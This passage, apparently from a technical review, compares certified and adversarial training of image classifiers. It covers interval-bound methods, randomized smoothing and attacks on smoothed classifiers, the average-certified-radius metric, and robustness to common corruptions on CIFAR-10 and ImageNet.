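Adding the two adversarial methods removes the agreement between certified and attacked accuracy. At 2/255, they have the highest attacked accuracy and the lowest certified accuracy, which lowers the correlation from 1.00 to −0.16. The minus sign means little, because Kendall's coefficient, which counts pairs of networks, is +0.11 for the same eight methods, with 15 pairs agreeing and 12 disagreeing. Adding more adversarial methods would lower both coefficients further.

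The reversal comes from the verifier's time limit. PGD and EDAC have a certified accuracy of about zero because the verifier ran out of time, not because it found adversarial examples. If AutoAttack's figures for these two methods are nearly right, a complete verifier with unlimited time would rank them first at 2/255, and the correlation would be close to 1 again.

Certified accuracy therefore depends on both how robust a network is and how easy its robustness is to prove. Ease of proof varies relatively little among networks trained on interval bounds, so differences in their certified accuracy mostly reflect robustness. It varies enormously between certified and adversarial training, so certified accuracy is almost useless for predicting which network would better withstand an attack, and choosing between the two kinds of training requires attacking the networks.

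### Certified training tuned for attacked accuracy

Mao and colleagues tuned the certified methods for certified accuracy, which may not give the best resistance to attacks. De Palma and colleagues instead tuned MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP for accuracy under attack. One reason to expect this to work is that stronger adversarial training already tightens a network's interval bounds. On CIFAR-10 at radius 24/255, the average loss computed from interval bounds was about 3.3 million after training with N-FGSM (a noisy single-step attack), 213,000 with five-step PGD and 26,000 with ten-step PGD.

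They first tested whether interval bounds can prevent catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse of single-step adversarial training. They trained an 18-layer residual network with plain FGSM for 30 epochs. At a radius of 8/255, its accuracy under PGD fell to almost zero about halfway through training, and at 24/255 it was zero by the third epoch. Adding either interval loss prevented the collapse at both radii.

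MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP needed very different values of the weight α because interval bounds become extremely large in deep networks. Before training, this network's interval loss at 24/255 averaged about 2 × 10¹⁶. MTL-IBP multiplies the interval loss by α, so α had to be as small as 10⁻⁸. Exp-IBP raises the loss to the power α, and with α = 0.02 a loss of that size contributes a factor of only about 2.1. MTL-IBP was too sensitive to be reliable. On SVHN at 12/255, it caused a collapse in a setting where N-FGSM alone never collapsed, and De Palma and colleagues dropped it from their later experiments.

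They also proposed a penalty called ForwAbs, which takes one pass through the network, whereas interval bounds take about two. It starts with the width of the input interval, 2ε for every pixel value, and multiplies the list of widths by the absolute values of each layer's weights in turn. The penalty is the sum of the widths at the output, multiplied by a coefficient λ.

ForwAbs does not account for the ReLU, as the two-pixel network from the previous section shows. At radius 0.1, both inputs have width 0.2, and both first-layer neurons have width 0.4 before the ReLU. With IBP, the ReLU cuts the second neuron's interval from [−0.2, 0.2] to [0, 0.2], but ForwAbs keeps the width at 0.4. The output widths therefore add up to 0.8 with ForwAbs and 0.6 with IBP.

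Since a ReLU never widens an interval, the ForwAbs total is always at least as large as the IBP total. For a plain ReLU network, the ForwAbs total depends only on the weights and the radius, not on the image. Half of it, divided by ε, is a global Lipschitz constant that limits the summed change in the scores per unit of ℓ∞ distance. ForwAbs thus penalises a very loose version of the Lipschitz condition, and its coefficient had to be very small on the deep network, sometimes below 10⁻²⁰. An ordinary penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not tighten the interval bounds comparably.

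ForwAbs also prevented the collapse. When each method was combined with N-FGSM, Exp-IBP reached 13.7% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 24/255 and ForwAbs reached 12.9%, compared with 12.4% for five-step PGD training and 15.8% for ten-step. Both methods took less time than five-step PGD. However, the settings tuned for 24/255 considerably reduced accuracy under attack at 12/255.

The certified methods matched or beat ELLE-A, the local linearity penalty, on CIFAR-10 at radii of 20/255 and above, but ELLE-A did much better than the certified methods on CIFAR-100 at every radius.

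### The long training schedule

Certified training did best with the seven-layer network used in CTBench, trained for 160 epochs with a radius that grew gradually over the first half of training. In this setup, De Palma and colleagues included pure IBP, which trains without attacks. The table gives average AutoAttack accuracy over five runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
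|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 5.52% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |
| ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% | 4.31% |
| Exp-IBP | 38.44% | 20.72% | 14.79% | 3.25% |
| IBP | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |

Pure IBP beat ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10 by 1.6 points at 24/255 and by 0.6 points at 16/255, though the 0.6-point lead is within the variation between runs. It was more than ten points behind at 8/255 and also lost on CIFAR-100.

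Stronger attacks could not reverse these two wins. Interval bounds alone certify 21.62% of test images for the IBP networks at 16/255 and 16.56% at 24/255. Both figures exceed the attacked accuracy of the PGD networks, which a better attack could only lower. These wins are therefore much firmer than SABR's 18-image lead over PGD in CTBench.

How much certification helps against attacks therefore depends on the radius. At 24/255, the settings with the highest attacked accuracy on CIFAR-10 also had tight interval bounds, and Exp-IBP worked best with α = 0.75. At 8/255, the best α was 0.005, and interval bounds could certify none of the resulting network's predictions. Its attacked accuracy of 38.44% exceeds that of every certified method in CTBench and the 36.50% De Palma and colleagues measured for the best published network trained with such losses. Tuning for certificates had evidently reduced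 attacked accuracy somewhat.

Exp-IBP reached 16.45% at 24/255 when it was trained with five-step PGD, a stronger attack, instead of N-FGSM. This was higher than ten-step PGD training and close to pure IBP.

### Depth, difficulty and low accuracy

Certified training is competitive with adversarial training only on shallow networks. De Palma and colleagues trained three networks on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 24/255, using the short 30-epoch schedule. The interval loss is an average measured before training.

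| Network | Interval loss | Exp-IBP, attacked | PGD (10 steps), attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer residual | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 13.67% | 15.83% |
| 7-layer | 8.7 × 10⁵ | 14.50% | 16.03% |
| 5-layer | 1.1 × 10⁴ | 15.26% | 15.28% |

Exp-IBP improves as the network gets shallower, and it matches PGD training on the five-layer network. About a quarter of the narrowing in the gap comes from PGD training getting worse on the smallest network. PGD training on seven layers still gives the best result in the table. De Palma and colleagues attribute the trend to the interval loss. A deep network starts with far looser bounds, so tightening them enough to help requires a larger sacrifice elsewhere.

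Certified training also compares less well with adversarial training on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, none of the certified methods beat multi-step PGD training on any of the three networks, which De Palma and colleagues attribute to the larger number of classes. CTBench shows a similar pattern. Certified training is competitive on MNIST but well behind on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. With more classes, the correct class must outscore more alternatives throughout the ball, but the datasets with more classes also have more varied images, so these results can't separate the two explanations.

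At the radii where IBP does better, neither method is much use in practice. IBP's 16.73% at 24/255 is less than seven points above the 10% from always giving the same answer. Its clean accuracy there is 23.5%, compared with 40.0% for ten-step PGD. Its interval loss is 2.22, barely below the 2.30 (ln 10) from giving all ten classes equal probability.

IBP may do better here partly because its networks give almost the same scores to every image. Such networks are easy to certify and hard to attack, and at a very large radius they lose less accuracy from their nearly constant scores than they would from failing under attack. A robust classifier is possible in principle at 24/255, or about 0.094, since Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart, but neither kind of training comes close to producing one.

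### The best results in late 2026

On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, the best accuracy under attack is about 74%, according to Brau and colleagues' October 2026 review. The highest certified accuracy from a deterministic method still seems to be SortNet's 41.78%, from 2024, which is about 32 points lower. For ordinary ReLU networks, the best certified accuracy is the 35.84% that Melis and colleagues reported in June 2026, about 38 points below the best accuracy under attack. In February 2026, De Palma also described certified networks as having lower clean accuracy and less robustness to attacks than adversarially trained ones.

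Most of this gap seems to come from scale. Without generated images, EDAC reached 42.48% attacked accuracy on a seven-layer network, and SortNet reached 39.72% certified accuracy. These figures are less than three points apart, although the networks differ in design and EDAC's clean accuracy is far higher. The network with 74% attacked accuracy trained on 300 million generated images and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. SortNet and similar networks gained little from more than a million generated images, so training at the larger scale would probably not bring certified accuracy near 74%.

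The gap is much smaller at 2/255. Melis and colleagues' best network has a certified accuracy of 65.20%, and its PGD-trained teacher, with the same architecture, has an accuracy under attack of 72.41%. Larger adversarially trained networks would presumably do better than this teacher, so the gap between the best networks of each kind is probably more than seven points.

Adversarial training is also approaching a limit. Brau and colleagues cite a scaling law, fitted to networks of different sizes, in which accuracy under attacks of size 8/255 plateaus at about 90%. Reaching that plateau would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the current best network used. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude is very uncertain, but it suggests that adding computation alone won't be a practical way to reach 90%.

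Part of the missing 10% may not be due to flaws in the networks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that some of the attacked images behind this plateau are invalid because they also fool people. In these images, the perturbation has changed what the picture appears to show. A network that kept the original label would satisfy local robustness and count as correct, but people would disagree with that label. The usual assumption that every image in the ball has the same true label is therefore already slightly wrong at 8/255, and neither certified nor attacked accuracy should be expected to reach 100%.

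## Randomized smoothing

The certified methods described so far constrain a network's layers or add computed bounds to its training loss. Randomized smoothing works with a classifier of any size or design and changes only how that classifier labels an image. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Lecuyer and colleagues first proved a guarantee for this procedure. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then proved the largest radius around an image within which the label can be guaranteed from the vote alone.

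### From a vote to a radius

Call the underlying network f the base network. The smoothed classifier g gives an image x the label that f is most likely to return for x plus noise, where the noise in each pixel value is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label, A, as the candidate.
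2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get the label A.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower bound on p_A, the probability that f returns A. The bound may be wrong with a probability of at most 0.1%.
4. If the bound is above one half, return A with a certified ℓ2 radius. Otherwise, abstain.

If p_B is the probability of the runner-up, the radius is

R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

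Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is (0.25/2) × (1.28 − (−1.28)), or about 0.32.

The four steps estimate only p_A and assume the worst case, in which all the remaining probability belongs to one rival class. The formula then becomes σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A), which is zero or negative when p_A is at or below one half. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the two-class formula can still certify such images. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.2, the two-class formula gives a radius of about 0.07.

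To see where the formula comes from, suppose an attacker moves the image by δ. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and A's share of the vote may fall. With only two classes, the worst possible f has a flat class boundary perpendicular to δ, and A's share falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the example, a shift of 0.2 lowers A's share from 90% to 68.5% at worst. A shift of 0.32 can lower it to 50%, so the guarantee ends there. This worst-case f is consistent with the vote, so no larger radius can be proved from the vote alone. Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so g is usually robust somewhat beyond its certified radius.

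### The slope of the smoothed classifier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) gave another proof in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* that connects smoothing to the Lipschitz condition. They scored each class by Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the class's probability under noise, and proved that the slope of this score never exceeds 1/σ for any f, even though f's own label jumps at class boundaries.

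The radius follows in the same way as the margin certificate. A shift of length ‖δ‖ lowers A's score by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raises a rival's by at most the same amount, so the label cannot change while 2‖δ‖/σ is less than the gap between the two scores. Rearranging gives R. The Lipschitz constant, 1/σ, comes from the noise rather than from the layers, as it would in a network with a built-in Lipschitz bound.

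The raw probabilities also have a bounded slope, but they give a weaker certificate. Salman and colleagues show that the slope is at most about 0.8/σ, which certifies a radius of only 0.125 in the example. The best possible bound is half as large, but it still certifies a radius of only 0.25.

Doubling σ halves the slope limit, but the radius grows only if f can still classify the noisier copies. The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, it has a typical ℓ2 length of about 13.9, more than 40 times the radius of 0.32. *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Nandy, Saha and colleagues, 2021) reports that an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 95.2% on clean images to 10.9% on images with this noise, about the level of guessing. Researchers therefore usually train base networks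 on noisy images.

The choice of σ trades accuracy against reach. The table gives results for the ImageNet networks that Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy images.

| σ | Clean accuracy | Certified, radius 0.5 | Certified, radius 1 | Certified, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% |

The zeros come from the sampling. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. The limit rises slowly with the number of copies, from 1.5σ for 100 copies to 2.7σ for 2,000.

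Raising σ eventually stops helping. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that the region in which g returns a given class can shrink as σ grows and eventually vanish. In its experiments, the average certified radius peaked at a σ between 0.5 and 1.

### The base network has no guarantee

The certificate covers the smoothed classifier g but not the base classifier f. Even where g has a certified radius of 0.32, f may misclassify an image at distance 0.001, because a small region of wrong labels hardly changes the vote. Certifying g with 100,000 noisy copies therefore gives no guarantee if f is deployed by itself.

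A program can only approximate g. In everyday use, it classifies far fewer copies and abstains if the vote counts for the top two labels are too close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and 100 copies per image, Cohen and colleagues' program took 0.15 seconds per image, reached 65% accuracy and abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can't change g's label but can make the program abstain much more often by pushing the vote towards a tie.

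Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which amounts to at most ten wrong certificates on average in a test set of 10,000 images. A successful attack inside the certified radius could therefore be due to chance rather than a faulty certifier, though this should be very rare.

### Attacking the vote

A fair test has to attack the smoothed classifier g, which classifies by a vote over noisy copies of the input, because accuracy under attack is an upper limit on g's certified accuracy only if the attacks target g.

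Cohen and colleagues suggested attacking a smoothed classifier by looking for an image x′ whose noisy copies have a high average loss, but they found this ineffective. Salman and colleagues explain that this attack searches for an adversarial example of the base classifier f that survives noise, rather than an adversarial example of the smoothed classifier. Their attack, SmoothAdv, first averages the correct class's probability over the noisy copies and then takes the loss of that average.

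An example with three noisy copies and two classes shows why the order matters. At one candidate image, f gives the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.0001. At another, it gives 0.4 for all three copies. The older attack maximizes the average loss, which is 3.14 at the first candidate and 0.92 at the second, so it would choose the first, where the correct class still wins the vote by two to one. SmoothAdv maximizes the loss of the average probability, which is 0.51 at the first and 0.92 at the second, so it would choose the second, where f mislabels all three copies.

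SmoothAdv needs the gradient of an average over all possible noise, which it estimates from a sample. The gradient at a single noisy copy mostly reflects that copy's noise, and following it may have little effect on the other copies. With one copy per step, SmoothAdv was a weaker attack on the vote than ordinary PGD on the base network. It became stronger as Salman and colleagues added copies, up to about 128, and accuracy under attack fell towards certified accuracy. They also tried a method that can attack the vote directly without gradients of f, but it was quite weak, probably because its estimates were too noisy.

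If an evaluation uses too few noisy copies of each image, PGD gets poor gradient directions and the smoothed classifier can seem more robust than it is. Networks with masked gradients can seem too robust for the same reason.

### Training against attacks on the vote

Salman and colleagues then used SmoothAdv for training. For each training image, they searched for a nearby image that lowered g's confidence in the correct class, added noise to it and trained f on the result. They did not change the certification procedure. The table compares certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, using the best network for each ℓ2 radius. The extra data in the last row are a downsized ImageNet and 500,000 unlabelled images.

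| Training | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 61% | 43% | 22% | 13% | 7% |
| SmoothAdv | 73% | 58% | 38% | 29% | 18% |
| SmoothAdv, extra data | 81% | 63% | 37% | 29% | 18% |

So training against attacks did raise certificates, and by a lot. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 49% to 56%. The certified accuracies of the CIFAR-10 networks trained with SmoothAdv were even higher than the attacked accuracies of the networks trained on noise only. A stronger attack could only have widened that gap, so the improvement in robustness is real and doesn't just reflect easier proofs. (An abstention counted as a success for the attack, but with 100,000 copies that happens only when the top two classes are almost tied.)

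By contrast, a verifier could certify almost no robustness for PGD-trained networks. A smoothed classifier's certified radius depends only on the vote and the noise level σ, so any training that makes the vote more decisive also increases the radius. The attack used in training has to target the vote, though, as SmoothAdv's does. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network, with or without added noise, gave noticeably smaller certified radii.

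The effect on clean accuracy depended on the size of the training attacks. With σ = 0.25, the noise-only network had 75% clean accuracy and 43% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. In one set of SmoothAdv runs, attacks of size 0.25 raised these to 77% and 51%. Attacks of size 1 gave 64% and 53%, and increasing the size to 2 lowered both, to 53% and 46%.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, trained a stronger noise-only baseline on four noisy copies of each image at a time. With σ = 0.25, it reached 81.3% clean accuracy and 50.0% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with 73.4% and 57.0% for a SmoothAdv network. Against this baseline, SmoothAdv gains 7 points at radius 0.5, about half the original 15, but loses 8 points of clean accuracy. At radius 0.25, its certified accuracy is about a point lower.

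Smoothing also provides certificates in the ℓ∞ norm, because on CIFAR-10 an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.435 contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255. In 2019, Salman and colleagues used this to certify 68.2% of test images at 2/255, with 86.2% clean accuracy. That is still higher than the 65.20% that Melis and colleagues reached with interval bounds in 2026, although the smoothed network is much larger and its guarantee is only probabilistic. The conversion works badly for larger balls. Covering the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, at which the 2019 networks certify about 25% of images, while interval bounds certify 35.84% at 8/255.

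### Average certified radius

Researchers often summarise a smoothed classifier by its average certified radius (ACR), the mean radius over the test set, with a radius of zero for every misclassified image. Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using ACR. They surveyed 13 papers on general smoothing methods and found that seven claimed the best results based on ACR alone, without an improvement at every radius.

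They mainly object that the radius grows extremely fast as p_A approaches 1. With σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3 to about 3.0. Raising it from 0 to 0.76 on an image that g originally misclassified adds only about as much. A few easy images with near-unanimous votes can therefore offset many failures.

A classifier that always gives the same answer can have an arbitrarily large ACR, given enough noisy copies of each image. Sun and colleagues compare it with a useful classifier that has p_A = 0.9 on every image, using a test set with two equally common classes and σ = 1. With 100 copies per image, the useful classifier has the higher ACR, 0.756 versus 0.750. With 200 or more, the constant classifier has the higher ACR (0.913 versus 0.909 at 200). As the number of copies grows, the useful classifier's ACR levels off at 1.28.

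To test whether this matters for real networks, they designed a training method that favours easy images. It discards the training images that the network often misclassifies under noise, samples the easiest ones more often and searches for noise that still fools the network on them. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5. CAT-RS had the best previous ACR.

| Training | ACR | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
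|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Easy images favoured | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The networks' ranking by ACR is the exact reverse of their ranking by clean accuracy. The best network in this table depends on whether small or large perturbations matter more, and ACR alone does not show this.

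Favouring easy images can also be a reasonable design decision. Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022) do so explicitly with CAT-RS, the training method they introduce in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*. CAT-RS trains on only the easier noisy copies of a hard image, and searches for the worst noise only when the network classifies every sampled copy correctly. They argue that some noisy copies are too damaged to classify, and that forcing the network to fit them makes it memorise noise and generalise worse.

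An experiment by Sun and colleagues partly supports this argument. When their only change was to discard hard training images, clean accuracy at σ = 0.5 was 68.4%, close to the 68.7% from noise-only training, and certified accuracy was higher at every radius measured (49.5% against 45.7% at radius 0.5, for example). At σ = 1, however, discarding hard images lowered clean accuracy from 51.5% to 46.8%. Discarding hard images therefore sometimes improves the classifier and sometimes only raises the ACR, and distinguishing the two requires looking at the separate accuracies.

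Sun and colleagues acknowledge that newer methods have made progress at large radii. They suggest replacing ACR with the best certified accuracy at each radius over all values of σ, or with the full distribution of p_A over the test set.

### One classifier for both kinds of robustness

Adversarially trained networks resist attacks well but handle heavy noise badly, so smoothing them directly gives poor certificates. Nandy and colleagues found a partial fix that needs little computation. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale neuron values using averages from the training images. These averages are wrong for noisy images, so Nandy and colleagues recalculated them on a batch of noisy images without changing any weights. For a CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ2 attacks of size 1, this raised accuracy at σ = 0.5 from 21.5% to 64.9%. For an ordinary network, it raised accuracy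 only from 10.6% to 22.0%.

With σ fixed at 0.5, the adapted networks had about the same certified accuracy as SmoothAdv networks. Adversarial training had therefore already produced much of what smoothing requires, but the normalisation layers masked it. Networks with robust overfitting, which are less robust to attacks on test images, also had lower certified accuracy after adaptation, so robustness to attacks and certified robustness were positively correlated in these experiments.

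Nandy and colleagues describe their result as certified robustness with no loss of accuracy on clean or attacked images, "using the same classifier". This is misleading because the label and the certificate come from different classifiers. The original network supplies the label, and its accuracy under attack is unchanged because the network is unchanged. The certificate covers the vote of the adapted network, so it remains valid even if an attacker fools the original network inside the certified radius. Taking the label from the vote would fix this, but accuracy under attack would then have to be measured by attacking the vote.

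Their best results also rely on Auto-Noise, a procedure that tries eight values of σ on each image and certifies with the one that seems to give the largest radius. It raised the ACR of their best CIFAR-10 network to 1.102. But each σ defines a different smoothed classifier, and the procedure may choose a different σ for the attacked image than for the original. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) shows that the usual radius can then be invalid, because an image within that radius may get a different label under the σ chosen for it. This problem does not affect the results with a fixed σ.

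### Denoisers and the cost of certification

Another way to avoid training the classifier on noise is to remove the noise first. A denoiser cleans each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it, and the certificate applies to the vote of the two combined. Later versions use diffusion models as denoisers because these models are trained to remove Gaussian noise.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, combined a diffusion denoiser with a large vision transformer. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, this pipeline certified 51.6% of images at radius 0.5 and 48.2% at radius 0.75, compared with 47.6% and 41.1% for a ResNet-50 trained on noise. Clean accuracy was about the same, at 59.4% for the pipeline and 60.0% for the ResNet-50. The pipeline used 10,000 noisy copies per image and the ResNet-50 only 2,000, which may explain part of the pipeline's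 lead, although the difference in sampling should matter little at these radii.

Each noisy copy requires a full pass through the network, and a denoiser adds more computation. Certifying one image with 100,000 copies took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. At that speed, certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 42 hours. Brau and colleagues consider the heavy computation and the probabilistic guarantee the two main obstacles to using smoothing in practice.

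Predicting the radius with a trained model would be much faster than sampling, but it would not guarantee robustness within that radius. In *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024), the predicted radius exceeded the sampled radius for about a fifth of test images, typically by around 30%.

ProxC, a method from Zargarbashi and colleagues, still gives a guarantee, but a weaker one. It first runs the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images and uses the results to set a confidence threshold. It then approves a new image if the network's confidence on a single noisy copy is above that threshold. The label still comes from a vote of 50 copies, so each new image takes 51 passes instead of 2,000.

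The guarantee is that, on average, at most 5% of all images are both approved and open to an attack that changes their label. It does not cover any particular image, and the errors may be concentrated in a few classes. Because the 5% is a share of all images, the error rate among approved images can be higher. At radius 0.14, ProxC approved 56% of ImageNet images for the ResNet-50, so up to 9% of its approvals could be wrong, although the measured error rate was less than half the guaranteed limit.

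ProxC's certified accuracy, in this weaker sense, was 48.5% at radius 0.14 and 28.0% at radius 0.5, compared with 56.1% and 47.6% for full smoothing. ProxC can also send the images it rejects to the full certificate, which recovers the lost approvals but needs an average of 829 passes per image at radius 0.14. For small perturbations, ProxC alone could be good enough to monitor a system or decide which images need a closer look. It would be a poor choice where an attacker can pick the image, because an average over all images is weak evidence about the one the attacker picks.

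## Common corruptions and other changes outside the certified region

A certificate guarantees nothing beyond its radius, and common corruptions usually change an image by far more than that. If certified networks are more accurate on images with noise, blur or fog, the improvement has to come from how they were trained. In tests on corrupted images, training for robustness usually improves accuracy under noise and blur but often reduces it under fog and low contrast.

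### How far damaged images are from the originals

Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 moves a typical pixel value by about 10 of its 255 levels, which looks like mild grain. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, point out that nearly all Gaussian noise in d dimensions has an ℓ2 length close to σ√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the length is about 0.04 × √3,072, or 2.2. The usual certified radius for networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound is 36/255, or about 0.14, so the noisy image is about 16 times farther from the original than the certificate covers. The noisy image is also outside the usual ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, because about 43% of its pixel values move by more than 8/255 and one such change is enough to put it outside.

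A few certificates reach that far. With smoothing noise of σ = 1, Jeong and colleagues' CAT-RS method certifies 16.8% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 2.25, but its clean accuracy is only 43.2%. With σ = 0.25, none of the smoothed classifiers they tested certifies any image at radius 1.

An image can lie outside the certified ball and still keep its label. Random noise is spread over thousands of directions, so its component in any one direction is typically only 0.04. If the class boundary were flat and 0.14 away, this noise would cross it about once in 5,000 tries. Real boundaries curve, so the certificate doesn't guarantee such a low rate, but the calculation is a reason to expect that robustness to small worst-case perturbations carries over somewhat to much longer random ones.

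Kireev and colleagues cite a related 2019 paper by Ford and colleagues, which shows that errors under Gaussian noise imply nearby adversarial examples. For instance, if a network mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.04, at least half of the copies are within about 0.09 of a mislabelled image. Reducing adversarial examples should therefore also reduce errors under noise. The argument doesn't apply to fog, which changes large areas of an image in the same way rather than changing each pixel independently.

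### Adversarial training and the choice of radius

Early studies reached different conclusions about whether adversarial training helps with corruptions. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that ℓ∞ adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images, especially with fog and low contrast. It found the same tendency on MNIST-C, but other researchers had measured gains on CIFAR-10-C.

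Kireev and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the training radius. Earlier studies had used published networks without tuning the radius for corruption robustness. Kireev and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at several ℓ∞ radii and averaged accuracy over the 15 corruptions and five severities of CIFAR-10-C. Ordinary training gave 74.5%, while adversarial training gave 73.8% at the standard radius of 8/255 and 82.7% at 1/255. A larger radius lowers clean accuracy, and beyond some point this loss outweighs the gain in robustness, so the network that best resists large attacks is not the best one for corrupted images.

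The benefit was much smaller on ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. Even with the best radius, adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 48.4%.

Training on random noise can improve accuracy on common corruptions as much as adversarial training does. When Kireev and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.1 to half of the training images, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C reached 85.0%, compared with 83.4% for their best adversarially trained network. Adding noise with σ = 0.05 to every image gave only 80.5%. That network had become tuned to one strength of noise, and its loss was higher on images with either less or more. Gaussian noise of a fixed strength nearly always lands close to the surface of a sphere, so training on it alone doesn't control the loss inside the sphere. Adversarial training didn't have this problem, because it looks for the worst point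 anywhere in the ball of allowed perturbations.

The benchmark somewhat favours noise training because three of its 15 corruptions are kinds of noise. In a comparison by corruption group, Gaussian noise training lowered accuracy on the weather and digital groups, while adversarial training raised it in all four groups. But every method compared, including adversarial training, lowered accuracy on fog and contrast.

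### Networks trained on interval bounds

Mao and colleagues tested their certified networks on MNIST-C and CIFAR-10-C, along with ordinary and adversarially trained networks of the same architecture. None of the networks had been trained on the corruptions. They scored each network by its accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones.

On MNIST-C, certified training improved this score over ordinary training for many corruptions. It failed most clearly on brightness, where adversarial training also failed. The effects, whether good or bad, were often large. When certified training did worse than ordinary training on a corruption, adversarial training usually did no better than ordinary training either. Mao and colleagues suspect that robustness to these corruptions conflicts with robustness to attacks.

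Certified and adversarial training didn't always help with the same corruptions. Certified training did better on images reduced to their outlines ("canny edges"), and adversarial training did better on images with added stripes. The training radius made little difference except in a few cases.

A method's rank by certified accuracy was also not strongly related to its rank on corrupted images. On MNIST, the six methods' certified accuracies differ by at most 0.31 points at each radius, which is too little to rank them meaningfully. CIFAR-10 is a better test because certified accuracy at 2/255 varies by 8.4 points. Mao and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10-C results as consistent with those on MNIST-C.

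On both datasets, networks with certified or adversarial training were more resilient than ordinary ones to blur, noise and pixelation, but less resilient to changes in brightness and contrast. Mao and colleagues explain that both kinds of training improve robustness close to the original image, while a global change takes the image outside that region. But mild noise also takes the image far outside the region, and the training helped with noise, so the direction of the change must matter as well as its size.

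These results may be compatible with those of Mu and Gilmer, whose adversarially trained networks averaged at least ten points below an ordinary one on MNIST-C, because a method can help with most corruptions and still have a worse average. If accuracy on one of the 15 corruptions drops from 98% to 10%, the average falls by about six points, so two such failures could outweigh many small gains.

### Accuracy kept and accuracy left

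Dividing by clean accuracy measures how much a network deteriorates, not how often it is right. The difference hardly matters on MNIST, where every network in the benchmark has a clean accuracy above 98%, but it can reverse the conclusion on CIFAR-10.

With certified training at 8/255, MTL-IBP has a clean accuracy of 54.28%, compared with 91.27% for ordinary training on the same architecture. Even if corruption did not lower the MTL-IBP network's accuracy, an ordinary network that kept 60% of its clean accuracy would classify more corrupted images correctly. The ordinary ResNet-18 of Kireev and colleagues kept 78% on average. If the benchmark's ordinary network keeps a similar share, it classifies about 72% of corrupted images correctly. At 2/255, MTL-IBP has a clean accuracy of 78.82% and would have to keep about 91% of it to match the ordinary network. This is possible, but showing that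 MTL-IBP keeps a larger share than the ordinary network would not be enough to establish it.

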